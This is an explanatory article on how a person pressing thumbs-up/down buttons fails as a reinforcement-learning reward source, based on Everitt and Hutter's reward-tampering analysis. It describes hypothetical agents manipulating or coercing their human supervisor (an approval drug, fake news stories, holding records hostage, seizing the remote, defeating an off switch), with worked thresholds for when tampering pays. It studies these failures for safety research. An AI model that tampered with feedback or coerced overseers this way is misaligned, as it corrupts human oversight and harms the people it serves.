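# Human-Supplied Reward in Reinforcement Learning: How a Person with Thumbs-Up and Thumbs-Down Buttons Fails as the Source of Reward

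## Reinforcement learning and where its reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high score. The score arrives as a stream of numbers called reward, which another program usually computes, as when a video game counts points. A person can supply the reward instead. In the simplest arrangement, the person watches what the learning program does and presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on a remote control, which sends the program a 1 for thumbs-up or a 0 for thumbs-down. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) analysed this arrangement, here called human-supplied reward, because it is a simple and natural way to set up reinforcement learning, and they reached a mostly negative verdict.

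### The parts of the set-up

In the example of a robot that cleans a house, the *agent* is the robot's control program. The *environment* is everything outside that program, including the rooms, the furniture, the dirt and the people who live there. Time is divided into steps. The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one step, including details such as whether anyone is asleep upstairs. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent through its sensors, such as a camera image and a bumper reading. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as driving forward or switching on the brush. The *agent's policy* is the rule for choosing each action based on the actions and observations so far, and it may be partly random. The *reward signal* is the number the agent receives at each step.

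An agent that chased only the next number would make a poor cleaner, since it would never spend a minute driving to a dirty room. Designers therefore have it maximise the *return*, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines as the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the next three presses are up, down and up, they contribute 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the robot runs indefinitely, and it makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. In Murphy's example, an agent earns a single reward of 1 on finishing its task, with γ at 0.99. Finishing in 15 steps is then worth 0.86, and finishing in 17 steps is worth 0.84. One can also read 1 − γ as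 the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. If γ is 0.99 and every reward is 0 or 1, the return cannot exceed 100, the value of an endless run of thumbs-up.

Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities.

### Hidden states and beliefs

In the simplest mathematical models, called Markov decision processes, the agent observes the entire state, but a cleaning robot observes only part of it. The robot cannot see a spill behind the sofa, and an image of a white door may match four places in the house. Researchers call this *partial observability*, and they call a model that includes it a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A robot that reacts only to its latest image will do badly, so its policy must also use earlier observations.

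The textbook way to use that history is to maintain a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. This requires a correct model of how the state of the house changes and what observations each state produces. Everitt and Hutter drop that assumption. Their agent starts with a possibly infinite list of hypotheses about the environment and a prior probability for each. In this literature, "belief" means only such an assignment of probabilities.

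For example, suppose the robot's list holds two hypotheses about the kitchen, initially equally likely. Under one, crumbs lie on the floor on 80% of mornings, and under the other, on 20%. Crumbs on the first morning raise the probability of the messy-kitchen hypothesis from 50% to 80%, and crumbs on the second raise it to about 94%. The robot then averages the two hypotheses by their current weights and predicts about a 76% chance of crumbs on the third morning. It picks the policy with the highest expected return *according to these beliefs*, which may not be the best policy in the actual house.

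Nobody can run this calculation exactly for anything like a real home. Murphy describes computing exact belief states and the policies based on them as "wildly intractable", and working systems instead use the last few camera frames, or a neural network whose internal memory summarises the past. Everitt and Hutter concede that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian. They study the ideal anyway because, they argue, any intelligent agent has an incentive to approximate it better, but they warn against inferring too much from such results about the systems people actually build.

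When a person gives the reward, that person is part of the unknown environment. The agent then needs hypotheses about what earns a thumbs-up, just as it needs them about the rest of the environment.

### Three sources of reward

The definitions so far don't specify what produces the reward r_t. In one of Murphy's models the environment sends it, and in another the agent computes it internally. This choice matters little for much of the mathematics, but it greatly affects what can go wrong. Everitt and Hutter classify their set-ups by where the reward comes from.

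A *preprogrammed reward function* is a program that its designers fix before the agent starts. For the robot, it might return 1 whenever the camera image contains no dirt and 0 otherwise. The designers may write it by hand or fit it to data such as human demonstrations, as long as nobody updates it once the agent is running. The agent can in principle have access to the function's code and inputs.

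Under *human-supplied reward*, a person rather than a program determines the reward by watching the agent, judging what it does and pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The agent has no description of the rule this person uses to turn what they see into a press (the *human's reward policy*), and it does not receive the person's view of the room.

A *learned reward function* is also a program, but it keeps training on data from people while the agent runs. The data may be demonstrations, stated preferences, or ratings.

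Most working applications use a preprogrammed reward function, and Everitt and Hutter give four reasons to expect a poor match between such a function and what its designers value. Designers do not fully know what they want, and they cannot put everything they do know into code. The function can be based only on the agent's actions and observations. The agent's actions may also affect things the designers did not intend, including the reward function itself. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that was supposed to win races instead went round in a small circle, collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could earn its reward even more easily, by pointing its camera at a clean patch of floor.

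The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Everitt and Hutter give in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reward is a measure, whether it comes from a dirt detector or a person pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and an agent that maximises reward makes it the target.

### Why people wanted a human judge

Unlike games, most useful work does not come with a score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, make this point about jobs from answering email to running a business: the objective exists only in the intentions of the user, who often has no more than an implicit grasp of it. Tidying a living room is one such task. The books go on the shelf, except for the one lying open on the armchair; the blanket is a mess on the floor but not on the sofa; the half-built model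 railway must stay where it is. A complete list of these rules would take weeks to write and still have gaps, yet anyone who lives there can tell at a glance whether the room is tidy. The same difficulty can arise in video games. Murphy mentions Minecraft agents that receive goals in plain language, such as shearing a sheep for its wool, where a single snapshot of the game may not show whether the agent has met the goal.

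So judging can be easier than specifying. Leike and colleagues also rely on the claim that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Many people who could never tune a piano can hear that one is out of tune. If this claim holds, a person can train an agent to do things that the person cannot do. The person also need not work out which of a thousand earlier actions led to the result, because the learning algorithm does that. Leike and colleagues were arguing for a trained reward model, but much the same advantages apply to a person with a button who judges outcomes and does not try to steer every movement.

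They state the claim as an assumption and name an exception. When a task can only result in "yes" or "no", there is little to evaluate, and checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. They expect checking to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce.

### Turing's pleasure and pain machine

The idea of teaching a machine by approval and disapproval is older than the term "reinforcement learning". Turing (1948) described a "P-type" machine in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that was not published until 1968. The machine has one input for pleasure and one for pain, both operated by a trainer. It starts with a mostly empty table of what to do in each situation. When it reaches a situation with no entry, it fills in a tentative one at random. A pain signal erases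 the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

*Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* (Rouly) recounts that Turing, who had no computer to run this on, carried out the rules himself with pencil and paper. He found the work "altogether too laborious at present". In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing (1950) returned to the idea and defined the signals only by their effect. Punishment makes the events just before it unlikely to recur, and reward makes them more likely, with no assumption that the machine feels anything. He had taught one such "child machine" a few things (presumably one of the 1948 design, though he does not say so), but he did not consider the experiment a real success because his teaching method had been "too unorthodox".

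In the same pages, Turing made an early criticism of the method. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Turing therefore proposed adding "unemotional" channels. The trainer would use reward and punishment to teach the machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, then do most of the teaching through those orders.

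More than fifty years passed before anyone reported an electronic P-type machine. Rouly built several, including a simulated mouse and a robot rodent that had to find its own charging station. In these versions, pleasure is the easing of a need such as hunger, which the system registers itself, without a trainer. Rouly thus replaced human-supplied reward with preprogrammed reward. Most of the 255 simulated mice with the learning mechanism failed to survive. Three adapted very well, having learned to stay near the food and not explore. Rouly considers the similarity to modern reinforcement learning only qualitative.

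Modern reinforcement learning developed around problems with clear numerical goals. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), the term "reinforcement" came from psychology and entered computing in the 1960s, while much of the mathematics came from control engineering, where a goal such as minimum energy use is easy to express as a number. Later successes, from backgammon in the 1990s to the control of fusion reactors, also had clear numerical goals. Lambert and colleagues think that human preferences fit these methods badly, because the methods are based on the assumption that the same action in the same state earns the same reward on average, and people's preferences drift.

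### A press compared with a trained reward model

Human feedback is now most familiar from the training of chatbots, where the reward usually comes from a model trained on human judgments rather than directly from a rater's click. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert and colleagues describe it, developers first have crowdworkers compare two answers and mark the better one. They use the pooled comparisons of many workers to train a reward model, a program that can score any piece of text. They then train the language model, using the reward model's scores as rewards.

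Each press on the remote control goes unchanged into the agent's return, so if the person hits the wrong button, the agent gets the wrong reward. When people give comparisons instead, a program estimates the rewards from many of them. The other comparisons can outweigh one careless click, but a mistake that most raters share will affect the estimated rewards.

The two arrangements also demand very different amounts of labour. Someone who rewards a robot once a second would press a button 28,800 times in an eight-hour day. Leike and colleagues note that learning an Atari game can take weeks of real time and conclude that human feedback on every interaction is usually impractical. A reward model, once trained, can score as many steps as the developers want to run.

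Which of the three sources RLHF falls under depends on when its reward model is trained. By Everitt and Hutter's definition, a reward model that developers freeze before reinforcement learning begins is a preprogrammed reward function, however much human data went into it. It counts as a learned reward function only if it keeps training while the agent runs, as in the scheme that Leike and colleagues propose. Human-supplied reward is a special case of learned reward in Everitt and Hutter's formalism, in which the training data are the numbers from the buttons and the reward program passes each number on unchanged.

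## The formal model of a person who supplies the reward

Everitt and Hutter describe each of their set-ups with a *causal graph*, a diagram in which the nodes are quantities and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For each node, they ask whether the agent's own actions could change it. If the node is a rule, they also ask whether it could be wrong from the start or whether something could make it give the wrong result. If it is a signal, they ask whether it could mislead. They acknowledge a limitation of the method, which is that it assumes the agent and its designers agree on what counts as a time step, an action and an observation.

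### The graph, node by node

The graph for human-supplied reward has six nodes. Suppose the robot is cleaning the living room while its owner sits on the sofa with the remote control.

- a_t, the action, is what the robot does at step t, such as driving under the sofa.
- s_t, the state, covers everything about the world that the other nodes leave out, including the dirt that nobody can see.
- o^H_t, the human's observation, is what reaches the owner's senses, perhaps half the carpet and the sound of a motor.
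- H_t, the human, is the owner considered only as a rule for pressing buttons, that is, the human's reward policy. The owner's memory is part of H_t, although Everitt and Hutter note that they could have given it a node of its own.
- u, the true utility, is how good the outcome is by the owner's own values.
- r_t, the reward signal, is the 1 or 0 that arrives at the robot.

In the intended chain of events, the robot's action makes the floor cleaner, the owner sees this, and the owner's values lead them to press thumbs-up. Everitt and Hutter draw the arrow from action to state in green to mark it as the influence the designer wants the agent to use.

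Three red arrows also start at the action and show the routes for tampering, each illustrated here with a hypothetical case. The first leads to the human. An agent might invent a drug that makes people approve of anything and give its supervisor an unlimited supply. The second leads to the human's observation. An agent might hack the supervisor's news feed and insert stories about how much good it has done. The third leads straight to the reward signal. A robot with its reward button on its head might discover that it can press the button by banging its head against a wall.

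### The equations

An appendix to the report gives an equation for every node. The one for the state is

s_t ∼ μ(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_t)

Here μ (mu) is the true environment. Chance picks the new state, with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the action.

The equations for the human side all use a *corruption function*, written C, which takes what a quantity would have been and returns what it actually is. When nothing interferes, C returns its input unchanged. Which C applies at a given step depends on both the action and the state, since a swing of the robot's arm is harmless in an empty room and may not be when the remote control is within reach. Leaving out the terms for random noise, the equations are:

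H_t = C^H(H_{t−1})

O^H_t = C^O(O^H_{t−1})

o^H_t = C^o(O^H_t(s_t))

r_t = C^r(H_t(o^H_{1:t}, u))

The owner's rule for pressing buttons, H_t, stays the same from one step to the next unless something changes it. O^H_t is the rule that turns the state of the room into what the owner perceives. It also carries over from step to step, though the simplified six-node graph omits it. Applying O^H_t to the current state gives what the owner currently sees, o^H_t, unless something interferes with that view. The reward is the button press that results from H_t, everything the owner has seen so far (the subscript 1:t) and the owner's true utility, unless something alters the signal on its way to the robot.

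Some kinds of tampering last longer than others. A robot that holds a photograph of a clean carpet in front of its owner corrupts one view and has to do it again at the next step. If it smears the owner's glasses, it changes the owner's observation function, O^H_t, and every later view suffers until someone cleans the glasses. Likewise, a robot that flips a single 0 to a 1 on the wire gains one reward, whereas a robot that turns its owner into someone who approves of everything keeps gaining rewards without further tampering.

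The agent's policy is the robot's control program, which chooses each action from past actions, observations and rewards. The policy also has a corruption function, because the program runs on a machine in the same house, where the robot's actions could damage or rewrite it.

True utility has no corruption function, so in this model an agent can change how its owner presses the buttons but not what is good for the owner. True utility is also a function of the sequence of states, so an owner who is delighted by a false picture of the house is no better off. Everitt and Hutter concede that some people would see no harm in corrupting a person's observations if it makes the person happy. They reply that far from everyone agrees, and cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that would give people whatever experiences they wanted. Fixing u also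 has a drawback, because the model cannot represent an agent that changes its owner's values for the better. If the robot's example taught its owner to care about tidiness, the model could represent that only as a change to H_t.

### Two things the agent does not know

In Everitt and Hutter's graph, dashed outlines mark quantities that the agent cannot observe, here the human and the human's observation. The state is also hidden from the agent, but that is true in all their set-ups. The two dashed nodes distinguish a person who supplies the reward from a preprogrammed reward function.

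In Everitt and Hutter's model, a preprogrammed reward function works from the agent's own observations. If the robot had the function's code, it could run it on an imagined sequence of camera images and compute the reward it would get. The robot may eventually learn its owner's rule, but even if it knew the rule perfectly, it could not compute the owner's reward this way, because it would not know what the owner was looking at.

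The two gaps make each other worse. A thumbs-down just after the robot has cleaned under the sofa might mean that the owner dislikes the noise, or that the owner saw no cleaning and thinks the robot has been idle. The robot should stop in the first case and carry on somewhere more visible in the second, but it receives a 0 either way. More presses help only up to a point, because there are strong limits on what anyone can infer from a possibly corrupted signal.

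In the full version of the graph, the red arrows are also dashed to show that nobody knows exactly which actions have which unintended effects. Everitt and Hutter remark that the known effects are easy to prevent. For example, a designer who knows that the robot can reach the remote control will put the remote on a higher shelf.

### Misalignment and true value

To say how far an agent's goal departs from its designer's, Everitt and Hutter compare two scores for a complete run. The agent's utility, ũ, is the return, except that even the first reward carries a factor of γ:

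ũ = γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + γ³·r_3 + …

The other score is the true utility u of the whole sequence of states.

One score depends on what the agent receives, and the other, true utility, depends on what actually happens. Everitt and Hutter therefore convert true utility into a score for the agent's histories by averaging it over the sequences of states that could have produced each history. Suppose a record of clean-looking images and steady thumbs-up comes from a clean house nine times in ten, and otherwise from a house with dirt under the rug. The record's converted score is nine tenths of the clean house's value plus one tenth of the other house's value.

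*Misalignment* is then the average absolute gap between the two scores:

misalignment = E[ |u − ũ| ]

where u now stands for the converted score. The average runs over the histories that result, in the true environment, from starting the agent with a given policy. It includes whatever happens after a change to that policy, so an agent that rewrites its own program halfway through does not escape the measure.

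Since the units of utility are arbitrary, Everitt and Hutter rescale both scores to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. They don't name a policy for these averages, but they must mean some reference range of behaviour, because averaging over the policy being assessed would make both expected scores 0 by definition and the comparison that follows meaningless.

They connect misalignment to usefulness with an inequality:

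true value ≥ agent's expected utility − misalignment

*True value* is the expected true utility in the true environment, or roughly how much good the agent does its designer. The agent's expected utility in the same environment measures how well it achieves its own goal. The result follows because true value equals the agent's expected utility minus the average gap between the scores, and an average gap can't be larger than the average of its absolute size.

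The inequality also holds without the rescaling, which allows simpler examples. If a robot earns an expected return of 7.2 and its owner's presses match the owner's values exactly, misalignment is 0, so the true value is at least 7.2. Suppose a second robot has seized the remote control and earns 9, while the house, on the same scale, is worth 0 to its owner. Misalignment is then 9, so the true value is only guaranteed to be at least 0, even though this robot earns more reward.

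The inequality gives a lower bound on true value, and an agent can do better than that bound. Everitt and Hutter say that most AI systems of their time did. Those systems had crude reward functions that would have served their designers badly if optimized to the extreme, but they did useful work because their limited intelligence and physical restrictions prevented this. For highly intelligent agents, Everitt and Hutter expect true value to fall rapidly as misalignment grows. They may well be right, but this is a further judgment about such agents and does not follow from a lower bound.

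### Any unbroken run of thumbs-up is optimal

Theorem 21, the main formal result about human-supplied reward, shows that any complete history of everything in the model has the highest possible utility for an agent that maximises the discounted sum of rewards, provided the reward is 1 at every step. This holds even if something has corrupted the signal, the person, what the person sees, the agent's own observations or its policy, in any combination, and even if the person initially punished tampering.

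The proof follows from two facts: the agent's utility depends only on the rewards, and no reward can exceed 1. Since every reward here is 1, the sum is as large as it can be.

The clause about punishment addresses the proposal to press thumbs-down whenever the robot meddles with anything. Everitt and Hutter discuss the same idea for preprogrammed functions that penalise tampering. They argue that it fails against an agent with a strong ability to tamper, because the agent replaces the function that punishes it. The equations allow the same move when a person does the punishing. The owner's resolve to punish is part of H_t, and there is an arrow from the action to H_t, so the agent can change that resolve. An owner who has lost the remote control may also still be resolved to punish the robot but have no way to do so.

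The theorem proves only that corrupted histories tie with the best honest ones, which is weaker than Everitt and Hutter's interpretation that a reward-maximising agent has an incentive to use every kind of corruption on the list. An honest history in which the owner is pleased at every step also has a reward of 1 throughout, so it is as good for the agent as any corrupted one. An incentive requires a further assumption, either that honest work will not earn a thumbs-up every time or that tampering is an easier way to get one. The theorem also applies only to agents that maximise reward, and whether training produces such agents is a separate question. Everitt and Hutter consider one alternative, an agent that uses the presses as evidence about true utility and maximises that utility, but they doubt that it could separate honest presses from corrupted ones.

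### When tampering pays

The strength of the incentive to tamper depends on how often honest work earns a thumbs-up, how much reward the agent gives up by tampering, and how heavily it discounts the future. In a made-up example with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If the owner praises honest work 80% of the time, because the owner misses some of it and dislikes some of it, the expected return from honest work is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

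Suppose the robot also knows a sure way to get a reward of 1 at every step forever, after some preparatory steps that earn no reward. Each unrewarded step multiplies the plan's value by 0.9. With one such step the value is 8.1, and with two it is 7.29, both more than 7.2. With three it falls to 6.56. So tampering has the higher value if it takes at most two unrewarded steps.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum return is 99 and honest work earns 79.2. The tampering plan is worth about 79.4 if it takes 22 unrewarded steps and about 78.6 if it takes 23. In general, tampering that takes n unrewarded steps is worth more than honest work when γ^n is greater than the fraction of steps on which honest work earns praise.

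| Discount factor | Honest work praised 50% of the time | Praised 80% | Praised 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 2 steps | 0 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 22 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 223 steps | 51 steps |

*The most unrewarded steps that a sure route to constant reward can cost and still beat honest work.*

More generous praise shrinks the incentive to tamper, and if the owner praises every step, the robot never gains from tampering that loses it any reward. But praise at every step doesn't tell the robot what to do. A lower discount factor also shrinks the incentive, but it makes the robot value distant rewards less. At 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for about an eighth as much as an immediate one, so the robot leaves distant rooms dirty. Everitt and Hutter describe the same trade-off for learned reward functions, where more short-sighted agents are probably safer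 but plan less well.

So far, tampering has been certain to work. If an attempt can fail, whether it is worth making depends heavily on what happens after a failure. Suppose that an attempt takes one unrewarded step, and that after a failure the robot returns to honest work without penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is above about 4%. If the owner instead switches the robot off permanently after a failure, ending all reward, the chance of success has to be above about 81%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corresponding thresholds are 44% and 89%. A credible off switch therefore raises the threshold more for a patient agent than for an impatient one, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the switch as well.

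These are also probabilities according to the agent's beliefs. A robot with no hypothesis in which banging its head produces reward will not plan to bang its head, though it might discover the effect by accident and learn from it.

### What the set-up gains, and the verdict

Replacing the program with a person removes what Everitt and Hutter consider the two hardest problems of a preprogrammed reward function. There is no reward program to misspecify, and the agent has no incentive to corrupt its own observations. If the reward comes from someone on the sofa, a robot that points its camera at a clean patch of floor only gets worse at finding dirt.

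*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) gives a rule for checking this gain on the graph. An agent may have an incentive to control any quantity that lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward, unless every path from the quantity to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions. In that case, the agent only has an incentive to get better information. The robot's camera image affects its reward only through what the robot does next, so the robot has reason to clean the lens but not to paint a picture on it. The human, the human's observation and the signal all have paths to the reward that bypass the agent's later actions, so the exception does not cover them. The state also has such a path, but changing the state is the robot's job, so the designer still has to decide which of the incentives found by the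 rule are acceptable.

The gain depends on the owner having a view of the room separate from the robot's camera. An owner who watched through that camera would see the painted picture, and the robot would again have an incentive to paint it.

A person can give wrong rewards even though no program computes them, and in this sense Everitt and Hutter call a human being a misspecified reward function for their own utility. People may press thumbs-up in a bad situation because they are under threat, as in Everitt and Hutter's scenario of a household robot that holds its owner's vinyl records hostage. They can also misjudge what they see. In the only real case among the examples for this set-up, an agent placed its hand so that it merely appeared to hold an object.

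They conclude that "Human reward offers more problems than solutions" and advise readers who mainly want solutions to skip to the next chapter. Theorem 21 alone doesn't justify this conclusion. The report has matching theorems for preprogrammed and learned reward functions, with practically the same one-line proof, so reward maximisation goes wrong in the same way wherever the reward comes from. A stronger objection to having a person supply the reward is that most of the repairs available for a reward function in code are then lost.

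One of these repairs, simulation optimisation, has the agent judge imagined futures by its current reward function, but if that function is not known, the agent has to guess. Another is to build an agent that protects its goal because it foresees how a change to the goal would change its later behaviour. This is useful only if the goal is a good one, and a good goal is hard to define from button presses. The remaining repair restricts the agent to plans that use its original sensors and motors, so it will not build a second set of controls to stage scenes for its own camera. This restriction offers no protection when the judge is a person, who looks at the room with their own eyes.

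### The later versions

The 2019 paper supersedes the 2018 report, according to a note on the report's title page. In the later paper, Everitt and Hutter no longer give human-supplied reward its own model. They say in the introduction that a sufficiently capable agent may find a way to tamper with the choice of reward, whether a program, a person or both make it. But they sort tampering by whether the agent changes the reward function, the feedback that trains the function or the function's input, and all three categories concern a reward function that exists as a program. They call having a person send a number at every step the "naive RL" approach, and compare it with richer feedback, such as demonstrations and verbal instructions, that may be more reliable and need less data.

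Several of the old examples, though not the hostage-taking robot, reappear in the 2019 paper as *feedback tampering*, meaning interference with the data that trains a reward model. The robot still bangs its head against the wall, but the button now produces training data. The approval drug and the false memories are almost unchanged, and the hacked news feed carries stories about "great" ways to train a reward model.

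The paper's main fix probably explains much of the change. It only works if the agent can find out what reward any state would receive without visiting that state. A program, unlike a person with a remote control, can answer thousands of such questions before each action.

The 2019 paper traces several of its methods to Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), where they appear under older names, including simulation optimisation and the reward function that ignores future training data. The paper therefore takes from the thesis methods for reward functions in code, but none that fixes the bare button press. The abstract of the version published in *Synthese* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, named only two kinds of tampering, with the reward function and with its input.

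## What button presses can and cannot tell the agent

Unlike a reward program, a person with two buttons rates only what has already happened, and each press gives the robot at most one bit of information, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. At one press a second, an eight-hour day yields at most 3.6 kilobytes. The total is usually lower, because a press that the robot could have predicted adds little. If every press has a 95% chance of being a thumbs-up, the average press carries about 0.29 bits, and the day's total is about one kilobyte. Generous praise therefore makes the presses less informative, though it also weakens the incentive to tamper.

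How much the robot can learn from a kilobyte of feedback depends on what it can assume about the owner's preferences. Suppose twenty things in the room can each be in the right place or the wrong one, which makes about a million arrangements. If the owner's opinion of one arrangement revealed nothing about the others, the robot would need a press for every arrangement, or about 36 days of pressing. If the robot can assume that the owner judges each thing separately, twenty presses may be enough.

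Good assumptions can therefore make up for a shortage of bits. But every press also depends on three things the agent doesn't know: what the person values, what the person saw, and how the person uses the buttons. Good assumptions for separating these are harder to find.

### The broken vase

Suppose the robot knocks a vase off a shelf, the vase breaks, and the owner presses thumbs-up. Before the press, the robot had four hypotheses about the owner. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of a thumbs-up if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

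| Hypothesis about the owner | Before the press | Chance of a thumbs-up | After the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds, saw it break, presses honestly | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Does not care about the vase | 30% | 1 | 50% |
| Minds, but did not see it break | 20% | 1 | 33% |
| Minds and saw it, but presses thumbs-up out of habit | 10% | 1 | 17% |

The robot has learned something, since the probability that the owner minds has dropped from 70% to 50%. But it will learn nothing more from breaking further vases in the same circumstances. After n such presses, the odds of indifference against an unseen breakage are

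(0.30 / 0.20) × (1 / 1)^n = 1.5

for every n. The hundredth thumbs-up leaves the robot exactly where the first one did.

An agent that only seeks reward can ignore this, because all three surviving hypotheses predict a thumbs-up, but it matters to an agent that treats the presses as evidence of what the owner wants. Suppose the robot loses 1 unit of cleaning by steering around a vase, and a broken vase is a loss of 10 units to an owner who minds. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner minds, the expected loss from breaking a vase is 5 units, so it should steer around it. If the robot had started out believing that the owner was thirty times as likely to be indifferent as to mind, it would put the expected loss at about 0.3 units. It would then break every vase in its way, and no thumbs-up would ever correct it.

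The tie depends on the hypotheses giving exactly the same chance to a thumbs-up. Suppose the robot believes that an owner who presses out of habit gives a thumbs-up 99% of the time, and that an indifferent owner does so 95% of the time because the crash is sometimes annoying. A hundred thumbs-up in a row multiply the odds in favour of habit by (0.99/0.95)^100, or about 62. Habit started out a third as probable as indifference and ends up about twenty times as probable. This near-certainty comes from the robot's two guesses about how often each kind of owner presses thumbs-up. If the guesses were swapped, the same hundred presses would make the robot even more confident that the owner is indifferent.

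To separate the hypotheses, the robot needs situations in which they predict different presses:

| What the robot does | Owner does not care | Owner did not see | Owner presses out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks another vase behind the sofa | Up | Up | Up |
| Breaks a vase in front of the owner | Up | Down | Up |
| Spills the owner's tea in front of the owner | Down | Down | Up |

The robot can break a vase in full view to test whether the owner missed the earlier breakage, and spill the tea to test whether the owner presses out of habit. But it must already know from another source where the owner is looking and that people dislike having their tea spilled. Both tests also do damage. Bringing the owner the pieces of the first vase would do none, but a thumbs-down might then be for the vase or for the interruption, and a thumbs-up might be a reward for admitting the breakage. None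 of these tests settles whether the press is evidence of the robot's goal or the goal itself. An agent might try to find that out by interfering with the signal.

### When any reward may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a simpler model than the six-node graph. Their *corrupt-reward Markov decision process* consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a finite set of rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities of moving between states, a true reward function Ṙ, and a corruption function C. In state s, the agent observes the reward

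R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The dot marks the true reward and the hat marks the observed one. The agent can see which state it is in, so its task is easier than the cleaning robot's, but it knows neither Ṙ nor C. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1, and elsewhere it may return the true reward unchanged. In the vase example, C turns a 0 into a 1 in the state where the vase lies broken behind the sofa. C is the same whether the owner missed the breakage or pressed the button out of habit.

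Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than it would have if it had known the environment from the start and followed the best policy. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the environments the agent has to allow for.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem (Theorem 11) for an agent that has to allow for every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Whatever policy this agent follows, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

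The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward x has true reward 1 − x. The corruption function undoes this change in the observed rewards, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both environments. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so a policy that earns more in one earns equally less in the other.

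Suppose a robot in a house with a kitchen and a hall always observes a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. Either these observations match the true reward, or the owner presses thumbs-up for exactly what they dislike, so the true reward is 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall. If the robot spends ten steps in the kitchen, its regret is 0 in the first case and 10 in the second. If it spends five steps in each room, its regret is 5 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

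Everitt and colleagues do not find this result surprising, since allowing every corruption function cuts all connection between observed and true reward. The theorem shows only that some assumption about the connection is necessary. They therefore add assumptions that sound generous:

- In some states, the designers have made sure that the signal is correct.
- Among the remaining, "risky" states, the signal is wrong in at most q.
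- The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can stay where it is.
- High rewards are plentiful. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2.

Theorem 16 concerns two agents. One maximises observed reward. The other maximises expected *true* reward and uses the observed rewards only as evidence, which is the alternative that Everitt and Hutter doubted would work. For any number of risky states and any q from 2 up to that number, there is a class of environments that meets all the assumptions and in which both agents have a long-run regret per step of

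1 − 1/(number of risky states)

With ten risky states this is 0.9, when no agent could lose more than 1.

For example, a house might have ten risky rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting them all, the evidence-weighing agent settles in the room that looks best to it, say the one showing 1.0. But the signal could be wrong in just two rooms, so that the room showing 1.0 is really worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 is really worth 1. The agent would observe the same numbers and make the same choice, so it would lose 0.9 at every step and never find out.

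This result limits what can be guaranteed more than it limits typical performance. Everitt and colleagues constructed the class of environments to produce it, and the safe states all have the lowest possible reward, so the agent can't do well by retreating to them. An agent with good reason to think such swaps are rare would expect to do well in the room showing 1.0 and would usually be right.

Random choice may be a partial remedy. A robot that chose among the ten rooms at random would average 0.55 in the swapped house, compared with 0.1 if it stayed in its favourite room. Everitt and colleagues found that deliberate randomness can limit the damage when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

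"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" attributes part of the difficulty of learning true rewards to every state being *self-observing*, meaning that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the signal exaggerates the reward of one room, the agent can't use evidence from another room to correct the error. A button press normally has the same weakness because it concerns whatever is happening at that moment. Theorem 19 in the paper shows that the agent can learn the true rewards when it can learn about each state from enough other states.

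### Separating values from habits

A button press is human behaviour, so it raises the more general question of whether an observer can infer what people want from what they do. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that attempts this, usually assume that people act optimally, or optimally with some random error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption.

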